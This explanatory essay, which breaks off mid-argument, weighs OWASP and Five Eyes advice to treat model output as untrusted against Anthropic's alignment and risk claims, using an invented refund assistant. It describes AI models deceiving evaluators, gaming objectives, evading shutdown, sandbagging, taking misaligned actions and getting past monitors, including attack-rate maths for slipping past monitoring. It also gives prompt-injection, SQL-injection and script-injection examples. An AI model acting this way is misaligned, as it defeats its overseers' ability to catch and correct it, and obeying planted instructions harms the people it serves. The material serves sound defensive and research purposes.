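# Alignment claims and the advice to treat every model output as untrusted

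## How a model's output becomes an action in other software

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues text. It computes which short piece of text (a token) is likely to come next, adds it to the passage, and repeats. When someone asks a chatbot a question, they read the answer and decide what to do next. In a growing amount of business software, another program receives the model's output instead and carries out what it specifies. This raises the question of how far engineers should trust that output, and whether they should trust a better-behaved model more.

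The effect of a model's output depends on the program that receives it. A chat screen displays the string `DROP TABLE orders;` as harmless text, but if a shop's database receives it as a command, the database deletes the record of every order. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in that security organisation's catalogue of weaknesses in language-model software, lists several ways that output can become an action. A system shell, the program through which administrators type commands to a computer, runs the model's text as a command. A browser runs a script that the model wrote into a web page. A database executes a query, a file system opens whatever path the model supplied, and a mail template carries the model's wording to customers. Payment services can also act on a model's output, since they move money on receipt of a few fields of text.

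### Tool calls and agents

Most of this traffic consists of tool calls. A tool call is a structured request containing only the name of an operation and its inputs, which other code carries out. The developer first tells the model each available tool's name, purpose and input format. *Handle tool calls*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, shows a request with the name `get_weather` and an input that gives the location as San Francisco and the unit as celsius.

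"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The model emits a request, and the developer's code runs the operation and sends the result back as text. This repeats until the model produces a response with no request in it or stops for another reason, such as a length limit. The code resends everything so far in each round, so a sentence from the first message is still part of the model's input ten requests later.

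Anthropic recommends a tool call wherever a developer would otherwise have to search the model's prose for a decision, because the tool's description fixes the format of the answer. The answer can still be wrong. If a developer requires a refund amount to be a number, the model can still return £3,850 when the correct refund is £38.50.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions. A chatbot that drafts refund letters for a clerk to send becomes an agent if it is given access to the payment system. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), adds that developers intend such systems to run without continuous human intervention. Some agents start other agents to handle parts of a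 task.

### One email, from inbox to payment

An invented online shop sells kitchenware and uses a language model as its refund assistant. The model has three tools: one queries the order database, one issues refunds through a payment provider, and one sends replies. The shop's application, which is ordinary code written by the shop's developers, sits between the model and everything else. A customer named Ruth Hale emails to say that the kettle in order 48213 arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

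The email starts a series of hand-overs between programs. Each hand-over is a trust boundary, a point where one program passes output to another that will act on it, and where somebody has to decide whether the second program should accept that output.

1. The application collects the email from the mailbox and places it below the developers' instructions, which tell the model to help with refunds and to follow the returns policy. It sends the whole to the model as one passage. (Trust boundary: from the mailbox into the model. A stranger's words are now part of the model's input.)
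2. The model responds with a tool call containing a database query that it has written: `SELECT item, paid, refunded FROM orders WHERE id = 48213`. Up to this point only text exists. The application extracts the query and passes it on, and the database runs it. (Trust boundary: from the model into the database.)
3. The database returns a row showing one kettle, £38.50 paid and nothing refunded. The application adds the row to the conversation and sends everything back. (Trust boundary: from the database into the model. This one is easy to overlook, because the shop owns the database. But a row can hold text that a customer typed, such as a delivery note.)
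4. The model emits a second tool call, with the name `issue_refund`, the order number and the amount, £38.50. The application hands it to the payment provider, which sends the money to the customer's card. (Trust boundary: from the model into the payment system.)
5. The provider's confirmation goes back to the model, which writes a polite reply. The application sends it, and Ruth Hale's mail program displays it along with any links or formatting it contains. (Trust boundaries: from the payment system into the model, and from the model into the customer's mail program.)

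Money moves only in the fourth step. The payment provider receives an order number, an amount and the shop's credentials. It has no access to the email, the returns policy or anything else that led the model to request the refund, so it can't tell a mistaken refund from a correct one.

The application is better placed, since every hand-over in the list passes through it. The shop's developers can put a check at any of these hand-overs, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners ask for controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. But Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's application receives the response, so the shop's code cannot inspect the call before it runs.

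### When the email contains instructions

Suppose a second email arrives about another £38.50 kettle. Below the complaint, the sender has written in white text on a white background that the manager has approved a refund of £3,850. Prompt injection is text planted in material that a model reads, which the model then follows as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The applicant only has to send the CV and needs no access to the recruiter's system.

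The weakness comes from the first step in the list, where the model received the developers' instructions and the stranger's email as one passage. Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Developers solved it by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current language models have no such separation, because underneath they only predict the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark the email as data and train the model to give their instructions priority. Both make an attack harder, but neither guarantees, as the database fix does, that data will never be treated as a command.

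The damage an injection can do depends on which tools the model can use. David C writes that, in the worst case, an attacker can do anything they could do with direct access to those tools. If the refund assistant had no tools, the hidden line could at most make it write a foolish reply. But if its output goes straight to the payment tool, anyone who can email the shop can try to operate its refund system.

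### Four safeguards that engineers often confuse

Four safeguards are commonly placed between a model's output and the resulting action. Each stops different failures, but people confuse them in conversation and may accept "it runs in a sandbox" as an answer to a question about wrong refunds. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners rightly deal with them under separate headings.

Output validation means checking, encoding or restricting a model's output before another program uses it. In the shop, a few lines of code can compare the requested refund with what the customer paid, and reject £3,850 against an order of £38.50. This is a deterministic check, a fixed rule that ordinary code enforces and the model's output cannot change. For the reply email, code can encode any script in the model's text as characters that the mail program displays instead of running. The developers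 could also restrict the output by writing the database query themselves and letting the model fill in only the order number. These measures act on the content of a particular output, and they cover only the problems that somebody anticipated. A £38.50 refund for a kettle that arrived in perfect condition passes, because the database has no record of the kettle's condition.

Limiting permissions, by contrast, settles what the assistant can do before any request exists. It follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access that the task needs. If the assistant's database account can only read the orders table, `DROP TABLE orders;` fails even though nobody wrote a rule against it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has write access across the whole file system. When a malicious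 insider asks it in one sentence to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both because its permissions allow both.

Permissions also become outdated. In another of their scenarios, a company's support-ticket agent checks its access rights once, at start-up, and relies on that result from then on. An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on, uses the agent's old permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Because the attack begins with the add-on, checking the wording of customers' emails would not have caught it.

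The shop's assistant can't do its job without a dangerous permission, the ability to issue refunds. Least privilege can cap refunds at £100 and restrict them to the card that paid, but it can't remove the ability to refund without removing the product. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Customers can't issue refunds, so taken literally, the rule forbids the refund assistant described here. The shop would have to split it, with one model reading emails and something else, which the emails can't influence, deciding on payment.

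Isolation limits the harm that model-written code can do. Suppose a customer attaches a spreadsheet of forty items, and the assistant writes a short program to add up the damaged ones. The shop can run that program in a sandbox, an environment with no network connection and no access to customer files. If the program is harmful, the harm stays inside the sandbox. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also want agents kept where they cannot write to the logs, so that they cannot alter the record of what they did. But a sandbox does not test whether the program added correctly, and it cannot contain a refund, which has to take effect outside the sandbox to be useful.

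The last safeguard is approval by a person. The shop might hold every refund above £100 until a clerk agrees to it. The agencies recommend this for actions that have a high impact or where a mistake would be serious, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. A clerk can catch things for which nobody wrote a rule, such as a photograph in which the crack is plainly a pencil line. But if the clerk sees only the model's summary of the email, a planted instruction may have shaped both the summary and the refund request, so the clerk can't rely on the summary to check the request. Approval by a clerk also takes time and costs money, both of which the shop presumably wanted the assistant to save.

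### Two statements about the same model

All four safeguards sit outside the model, and a shop could install them without knowing which model it uses. Alignment, by contrast, concerns how the model itself behaves. An aligned model is disposed to do what its developers and users legitimately intend, within the limits they set, and a model can be more or less aligned. Laboratories train models to be aligned, test them and publish the results.

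Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, describes the model as "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". In guidance from the same year, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly and plan deployments accordingly". If the shop runs its refund assistant on Opus 5, its developers have to decide whether Anthropic's statement is any reason to drop a check that the guidance would have them keep.

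## What it means to treat model output as untrusted

Untrusted output is output that other software may not act on until a check outside the model has passed it. The idea comes from web security, where developers treat everything visitors type into a form as untrusted, including what honest visitors type.

For language models, the usual reference is OWASP's entry on improper output handling (LLM05 in the 2025 edition of its list of ten risks, LLM10 in the 2026 edition). OWASP defines the weakness as not sufficiently validating, sanitising and handling a model's outputs before they go to other components. Whoever writes the prompt can influence the output, so connecting that output to another program is much like giving that person indirect access to the program. Ruth Hale, for example, has no account with the shop's payment provider, but her email can set off a payment.

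### The model as "any other user"

OWASP's first recommendation is to treat the model "as any other user" and take a zero-trust approach, in which a program checks every request, even one from inside the organisation's own systems. Under this approach, the program checks a model's output just as it would check text from a web form. Developers who would never paste a form's contents into a database command may well paste in a model's output, because it comes from a component they installed themselves.

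Comparing the model to a user slightly understates the risk from the model. A customer logged in to the shop's website can see only their own orders. The refund assistant works with the shop's credentials, so it can read everyone's orders and refund any of them. The first condition OWASP lists as making the weakness more damaging is that the application gives the model privileges beyond those intended for its users.

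OWASP also recommends encoding output for its destination, keeping it separate from database commands, restricting what a browser will run, and logging what the model produces. These techniques are older than language models. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs a public catalogue of software weaknesses, added an entry for unvalidated AI output (*CWE-1426*) in 2024, but discourages people from filing real vulnerabilities under it. Many cases that people call prompt injection appear to be familiar injection attacks in which the dangerous text arrived through a model. MITRE suggests looking first for the familiar flaw, such as a program that runs whatever text it receives.

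The vulnerability database behind GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three real cases under that label anyway. One is a flaw, published in November 2025, that let an attacker bypass a security feature in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code, two widely used programming tools.

### Three outputs before and after checking

Suppose the shop's developers now write the database query themselves, and the model supplies only the order number.

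```
Before:  "SELECT item, paid, refunded FROM orders WHERE id = " + order_number

After:   "SELECT item, paid, refunded FROM orders WHERE id = ?"
         (order_number travels separately)
```

In the first version, the application appends the model's text to the command. If an email has led the model to return `48213 OR 1=1`, the condition is true of every row, and the database returns every order in the shop. In the second version, the question mark is a placeholder for a value, so the database treats whatever the model wrote only as a value to look up.

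This technique, the parameterised query, doesn't cover every case. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) reminds developers that they cannot parameterise some parts of a query. Column names are a common example, so if the assistant may choose how to sort a customer's orders, the developers need a fixed list of permitted columns. And if the model writes the whole query, as it did when Ruth Hale's email first arrived, parameters can't help because the command itself is untrusted. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Insecure Output Handling* advises against executing such queries directly.

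The second output goes to a web page where the shop's clerks read the assistant's summary of each complaint. A customer has put a script in an email, and the summary quotes it.

```
Before:  <p>Customer writes: <script>copyLogin()</script></p>

After:   <p>Customer writes: &lt;script&gt;copyLogin()&lt;/script&gt;</p>
```

In the first version, the clerk's browser runs the script with the clerk's access, an attack known as cross-site scripting. In the second, the browser displays the same characters as text. MITRE cites a real program with the first version's flaw, a graphical interface to ChatGPT that validated the model's input but not its output.

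OWASP recommends matching the encoding to the destination, because different characters cause trouble in a web page than in a database command. It also recommends a strict Content Security Policy, which tells the browser where it may load scripts and other material from. An attack can work without a script. If the summary contains an image link to an attacker's server, with a customer's postcode in the address, the browser sends the postcode to the attacker when it requests the image. Encoding won't prevent this if the page is designed to turn the model's formatting into images, but a policy that allows images only from the shop's own server will.

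The third output is the refund request.

```
Before:  pay(request.order, request.amount)

After:   order = look_up(request.order)
         if request.amount <= 0:                            reject
         if request.amount > order.paid - order.refunded:   reject
         if request.amount > 100:                           hold for a clerk
         otherwise:                                         pay(order, request.amount)
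```

Encoding and parameters don't help here, because the number 3850 is harmless to a browser or a database. The shop has to write its own rules. The third line of the new version subtracts earlier refunds, so a customer who writes twice about the same kettle gets only one refund.

Each of these checks looks at one request at a time, so sixty £99 refunds in one night could all pass if each matched a real order. OWASP therefore recommends logging and monitoring that can detect unusual patterns, and it lists missing rate limits among the conditions that increase the damage. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging prompts, outputs, tool calls and administrative changes.

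### Checking form and checking meaning

Suppose that Ruth Hale's email is honest, but the model swaps two digits in the order number and requests a refund of £38.50 for order 48231. Another customer placed that order for the same kettle, and nobody has refunded it. The request passes every check in the code above, and the provider sends £38.50 to that customer's card.

A check of form needs only the output. For example, code can test whether an order number has five digits or an amount is positive. A check of meaning compares the output with facts held elsewhere. The shop's code already compares the amount with the order record, but it doesn't check whether the order belongs to the person who wrote in. MITRE's general advice on validating input covers both kinds of check, from correct syntax and type, through consistency between pieces of data, to the rules of a particular business.

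The second kind of check takes more work. Y-Security's *Test Business Logic Data Validation* (2023) uses US Social Security numbers as its example. A program can confirm by itself that a number has nine digits and isn't all zeros, but it has to consult another system to find out whether the holder is on a file of people who have died. Each application needs different checks of this kind.

The shop could compare the sender's email address with the one on the order. This would catch the swapped digits, but it would also reject Ruth Hale when she writes from work. A matching address also proves little, because senders can forge addresses and thieves can take over mailboxes. It would be safer to have customers log in before they complain. A login can't establish whether the kettle is cracked, but it lets ordinary code identify the customer and give the model access to only that customer's orders,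 so the model can't specify anyone else's.

### Untrusted, hostile and inaccurate

OWASP distinguishes improper output handling, which concerns what happens to a model's text before another component receives it, from overreliance, in which people or systems depend too much on the text being accurate and appropriate.

The two problems can occur separately. If a customer is called O'Brien, the model may copy the name correctly, but the apostrophe can still break a carelessly built database command. The assistant may also tell Ruth Hale that refunds take three days when they take five, and that sentence is still false after the application has encoded it so that every program can display it safely.

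Nobody in either example meant any harm, and several of OWASP's scenarios also need no attacker. In one, a chatbot passes its response unchecked to an extension that also has administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. In another, a coding assistant invents the name of a software package, and developers who look for it may download malware. Other scenarios involve an attacker, who might plant text in a web page that makes a summarising tool send out a user's private conversation. The recommended checks are the same in all of them, because the receiving program usually can't determine why the text is dangerous.

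OWASP's 2026 edition keeps the distinction between unsafe use and inaccuracy, but its data suggest that inaccuracy is the more neglected problem. Earlier rankings were based only on practitioners' votes. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that this time the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, classified the 6,639 that had enough detail, and gave them a quarter of the weight. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, while misinformation, the current name for the overreliance entry, rose from ninth to seventh. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest disagreement on the list.

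The fall to tenth is weak evidence that validation matters less, because the list ranks risks against one another. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the other entries became more urgent while this one grew in scope. It now covers pages that fetch outside material automatically, as in the postcode example, and terminals that execute control codes hidden in a model's text. Respan also includes insecure code written by AI assistants. Incident counts are also biased, because they include only what people report.

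When a model's output triggers actions, a wrong answer can cause a wrong payment. In OWASP's scheme, the refund to a stranger fits misinformation and excessive agency better than output handling. The order number was false, and the assistant could pay out based on it. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third on the list. Respan reports that the remedy is to send privileged requests through fixed rules that check them again when they are executed. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in the announcement from OWASP (2026) that security should proceed by "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what a system can access, decide and do.

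### The Five Eyes agencies go further

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026, covers the whole agent, whereas OWASP's output entry covers text passed to another program. Its main directive is also stricter. Organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and should never give it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies advise organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour and to put resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk before efficiency.

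The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe four groups of behaviour risks:

- Goal misalignment and unintended behaviour. An agent may find a shortcut that satisfies the letter of its objective and defeats the purpose, which is known as specification gaming. In the agencies' example, an agent with the task of maximising a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. Agents may also take extreme actions in pursuit of a goal, or misread an ambiguous instruction.
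- Deceptive behaviour. Agents may act differently when they appear to be under evaluation. Some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities and intentions. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal a security flaw it has found.
- Emergent capabilities and unpredictable behaviour. A model may acquire abilities that its designers did not plan, or combine tools in an unexpected order, so that a small error becomes a large one.
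- Malicious exploitation. Attackers may use prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), corrupted training data or specially constructed inputs. A compromised agent can then work like a disloyal employee, with legitimate access and an outwardly normal manner.

An example of specification gaming in the shop is that if the developers measured the assistant by how fast it closed complaints, it might learn to refund everybody, and each refund would pass the code above. The agencies' list is a good guide to what a plan should cover, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often an agent will misbehave, because the agencies give no rates and their examples are mostly hypothetical.

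The guidance discusses ordinary mistakes under accountability, where the agencies observe that language models "quite often make mistakes". Their advice on outputs therefore covers accuracy, which OWASP's output entry leaves out. They advise organisations to confirm the critical parts of an output against multiple sources and to run redundant agents that check one another. For a refund, the first suggestion seems much stronger. Two copies of the same model reading the same email could easily make the same mistake or follow the same planted instruction, whereas the order database would still show who bought the kettle.

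It is unclear whether the refund assistant counts as low-risk and non-sensitive. The agencies set no threshold, and ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A wrong refund of £38.50 is a small loss, though perhaps hard to recover. The assistant also reads customers' names and order histories, which many firms would call sensitive. On a strict reading of the directive, the shop shouldn't build the assistant. Yet the same agencies explain how people should approve high-impact actions, which would be of little use if agents never came near them. They also want mechanisms to stop an agent approved for low-risk work from taking on riskier work by itself, and they recommend widening access in phases. The directive is most workable if read as a limit on what an agent may do alone. The shop could then let the assistant look up orders and pay small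 refunds, while a clerk decides the large ones.

### What each document asks for

| | OWASP's output entry | Five Eyes agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Model output on its way to another program | The whole agent, including its access, behaviour, connections and records |
| Main request | Validate and encode output, parameterise queries, restrict browsers, keep logs | Limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and plan for unexpected behaviour |
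| Accuracy | Left to a separate entry | Confirm critical facts against multiple sources |
| Human approval | Not among its seven recommendations | Required before high-impact actions |
| What it leaves open | Which tasks a model should perform | How much risk counts as low |

Neither document says that all model output is malicious, forbids agents, or asks for a person to read every output. Deliberate attack is one of the four groups of risks the agencies list. In another, the first on the list, an agent can cause harm simply by misunderstanding a request.

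OWASP's recommendations also make no exception for a well-behaved model. The agencies want developers to improve a model's behaviour through adversarial testing and training in simulated environments, but they also ask for external controls. Similarly, MITRE lists training on good and bad examples as one mitigation, but still advises running the model without privileges because its output "cannot be trusted". It also warns that developers may rely heavily on input filters and model alignment in the belief that these work better than they do. It gives no figure for how well alignment works.

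## What laboratories claim when they call a model aligned

Laboratories publish evidence about how well alignment works, but they use the word "aligned" to make several different claims, and a laboratory can be right about one and wrong about another. It may be comparing a model with earlier ones, reporting how often the model behaves badly, stating an upper limit on the risk of catastrophe, or describing the character it is trying to give the model. Anthropic's documents include all four kinds of claim.

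### Comparisons, rates, bounds and aims

In its *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026, Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected customers, appears to be "the best-aligned model that we have released to date". The July system card for Claude Opus 5 makes a narrower comparison, based on an automated audit in which software puts a model through invented situations and another model scores its conduct. A better score by an earlier Claude model on the same audit would refute the claim about Opus 5, while refuting the claim about Mythos Preview would require showing that an earlier model behaved better in real use, which is much harder.

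To test what its audits miss, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to misbehave and then audited it. The audit failed to detect the model, although the model misbehaved under conditions that Anthropic considers plausible in real use. Audits had caught the misaligned models in all earlier exercises, and Anthropic's separate monitoring caught this one. A good audit result is therefore decent evidence about common behaviour but weak evidence about rare behaviour. A model could also be the best aligned so far and still be badly aligned, if its predecessors were worse.

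A measured rate is more informative, provided the reader knows what the laboratory counted. Inside Anthropic, another Claude model reads samples of Mythos Preview's work and flags anything suspicious. In the April report, it flagged 1% of the traffic it monitored. Most of these flags are probably false alarms. A second filter discards 95% of them, and researchers read about fifty transcripts a week. An earlier version of the monitor flagged 0.3% in an earlier period, so the increase could come from the monitor, the model or the work people gave the model. The count also omits whatever the monitor can't recognise. When a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, attacked the monitor, it caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy.

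The shop would need a different kind of rate, such as two wrong refund requests per 10,000 complaint emails. Its developers could check whether the figure holds for their customers by running the model on old emails and counting the wrong requests. A laboratory's own figures can still mislead. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

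Anthropic states its bounds on catastrophic risk in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk from the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April it rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August its rating was "low".

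These ratings concern enormous harms. The April report gives priority to models that could greatly increase the chance of later disasters, such as by raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. Such a rating is hard to disprove because "low" has no number attached, and even a catastrophe wouldn't strictly refute it, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, considers AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. A rating becomes easier to test when the laboratory publishes its reasons, since each reason can turn out to be wrong.

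Anthropic also publishes a constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act and why. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. These documents state aims, so they aren't false when a model falls short, though a laboratory's claim that it trained the model in line with those aims can be. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, lists among that report's disclosures that Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

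The aim sets the standard for the other claims. Under the August report's definition, as Mowshowitz quotes it, a particular computation inside the model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution. Two laboratories with different documents of this kind could therefore judge the same conduct differently. Mowshowitz suggests replacing "constitution" with a term that covers other companies' specifications.

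### How risk can rise as alignment improves

In its April report, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but found that it posed more risk than any earlier one. Anthropic also found it significantly more capable than its predecessors, and people gave it more autonomy. Its skill in software and cybersecurity made it better at getting around restrictions, and Anthropic had seen it take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. The company had also discovered errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but wrote that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

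These findings are compatible. In Anthropic's method, a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. Better alignment makes attempts less frequent. Greater capability makes an attempt more likely to succeed and can increase the damage, while autonomy gives the model more chances to act unobserved.

Suppose the shop replaces its refund assistant with a newer model that makes half as many bad decisions per action. Because the new model does so well, the shop lets it take three times as many actions without supervision and handle more expensive orders, so each bad decision costs twice as much.

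| Per month | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised actions | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Share that are bad | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected bad actions | 10 | 15 |
| Average loss from each | £40 | £80 |
| Expected loss | £400 | £1,200 |

The expected loss triples, because ½ × 3 × 2 = 3. To keep the loss at £400, the new model would have to make only one bad decision in 6,000, a sixth of the old rate. If the shop had given the new model the same work as the old one, the loss would have fallen to £200. So the additional risk comes from what the shop allowed the model to do after it improved. Anthropic likewise used Mythos Preview widely in its own research, model training and security work, sometimes without frequent human involvement.

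### The argument for a rating of "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger model for internal use only, which the report calls Model 2. One of its three main risk assessments concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with extensive access to an organisation might, for example, alter the results of safety research.

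The argument begins by defining risk as the catastrophic harm to be expected from misalignment after safeguards have done their work. Anthropic divides this into parts and breaks each part into three factors:

```
expected harm = probability that the misalignment occurs
                × harm if it occurs
                × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent
```

Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across such a wide range of inputs that training or testing should reveal it, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Five of the report's eight claims address these factors.

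| Type of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (claim 2) | Likely to mitigate catastrophic harm (claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (claim 3) | Somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm (claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence than in claim 3 (claim 4) | Likely to mitigate catastrophic harm (claim 5) |

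The other three claims support the whole calculation. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably can't work against oversight without leaving evidence. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough routes to catastrophe. It examined eight, including a model that quietly underperforms on safety research and one that copies itself out of the company's control. Claim 8 is that there is little risk from misalignment that someone has deliberately engineered, for instance by corrupting training data.

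Claim 1 is the most important, and Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if it were false. Much of the evidence against severe misalignment is that nobody has observed any, which is reassuring only if people would have observed it. Anthropic supports claim 1 with tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act.

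Mowshowitz thinks claim 1 is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise the tests and adjust its behaviour. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument. Mowshowitz also doubts that the company would notice a problem, because models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and only a retrospective review revealed it. This objection is serious because a laboratory that overlooks a fault in its own test can also overlook what a model did during the test.

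Claim 3 has a similar weakness. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", but each alone supports a weaker conclusion. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make it "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and an examination of how Anthropic trained these models each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Independent evidence can add up to a stronger conclusion, but experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment both rely on misalignment being visible, so they could fail together.

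Claim 5 depends partly on a misaligned model making more than one attempt, which would give monitors several chances to catch it. Anthropic had set out the mathematics in April. A model that attacks with the same probability at each of *n* opportunities is most likely to attack exactly once if it chooses a probability of 1/*n*. The chance of exactly one attack is then (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1), which approaches 37% as *n* grows. So even in this worst case, the model has about a 63% chance of attacking either never or at least twice.

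That is correct, but the 63% includes a 37% chance that the model never attacks. The chance of two or more attacks is only 26%, so a model that attacks at all is more likely to do so once than repeatedly. Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to tune its rate so exactly. But if the rate is even lower, an attack becomes less likely, and a model that does attack is even more likely to do so only once. If the harm is reversible, a monitor that usually catches a single attempt may be enough. The argument from repeated attempts is less reassuring for a rare attack that does permanent damage.

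Anthropic thinks the claims would probably still support a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz points out that claim 8 already rates one part of the total risk as "low". The total can't be lower than one of its parts, so the report's own ratings rule out "very low". Mowshowitz is inclined to call the risk "medium", but adds that nobody has strictly defined the difference between the ratings.

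### METR's review

On 20 October 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had claimed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

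METR thus accepted the rating but not much of the argument for it. A model can pose little catastrophic risk because it is well aligned or because it is not yet able to cause a catastrophe, and the word "low" does not distinguish between the two. On METR's account, at least, the rating does not show that the model is well aligned.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions after its comments. A right of veto makes a favourable review less convincing, because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed an unfavourable one. Anthropic allowed some severe criticism here, so the veto probably did little to soften this review.

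The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could therefore have checked every step of its argument and still thought too highly of the safeguards.

Limited capability also becomes a weaker reason with each new model. In one Anthropic test, models try to find the causes of problems that the company's researchers once solved. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview diagnosed 54.8% of them and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could substitute for its research staff. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company says it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most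 concrete tests no longer register improvements.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered another part of the same document, with much more access to non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automated research.

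Outsiders also have less experience with an internal model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. Model 2 has no public users, so it has no such record. Evaluators can partly make up for this by examining how companies use their own agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of this kind involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

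### What the claims promise about a single output

None of these claims means that a particular output is safe to execute. Suppose the shop's assistant again swaps two digits in Ruth Hale's order number and requests a £38.50 refund for a stranger. The constitution describes how the assistant should behave, and a comparison may show that it behaves better than last year's model, but the payment provider can't use either to detect that this request is wrong. A measured rate would be more useful, because the shop could estimate its monthly losses and decide whether a check is worth the cost, but it still couldn't tell from the rate which requests were bad.

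The catastrophe ratings don't cover this case. Anthropic explicitly excluded honest mistakes and intentional misuse from the risk it assessed in April, and the August definition of misalignment also excludes honest mistakes. An assistant could send £38.50 to the wrong customer every day without contradicting a rating of "low". These exclusions make sense in a report about catastrophes, but most of a shop's losses will come from honest mistakes and misuse.

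In the April report, Anthropic wrote that its staff "do not blindly trust the outputs of Mythos Preview". Staff usually review the model's work because it often makes mistakes, such as writing vulnerable code and overstating research results. In two incidents, the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the next filter did not pass them on to researchers, probably because Anthropic had designed that filter to look for routes to catastrophe.

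## Whether the security advice contradicts the alignment claims

Someone who reads a laboratory's system card and OWASP's recommendations on the same afternoon might reason like this:

1. Engineers can trust the output of an aligned model.
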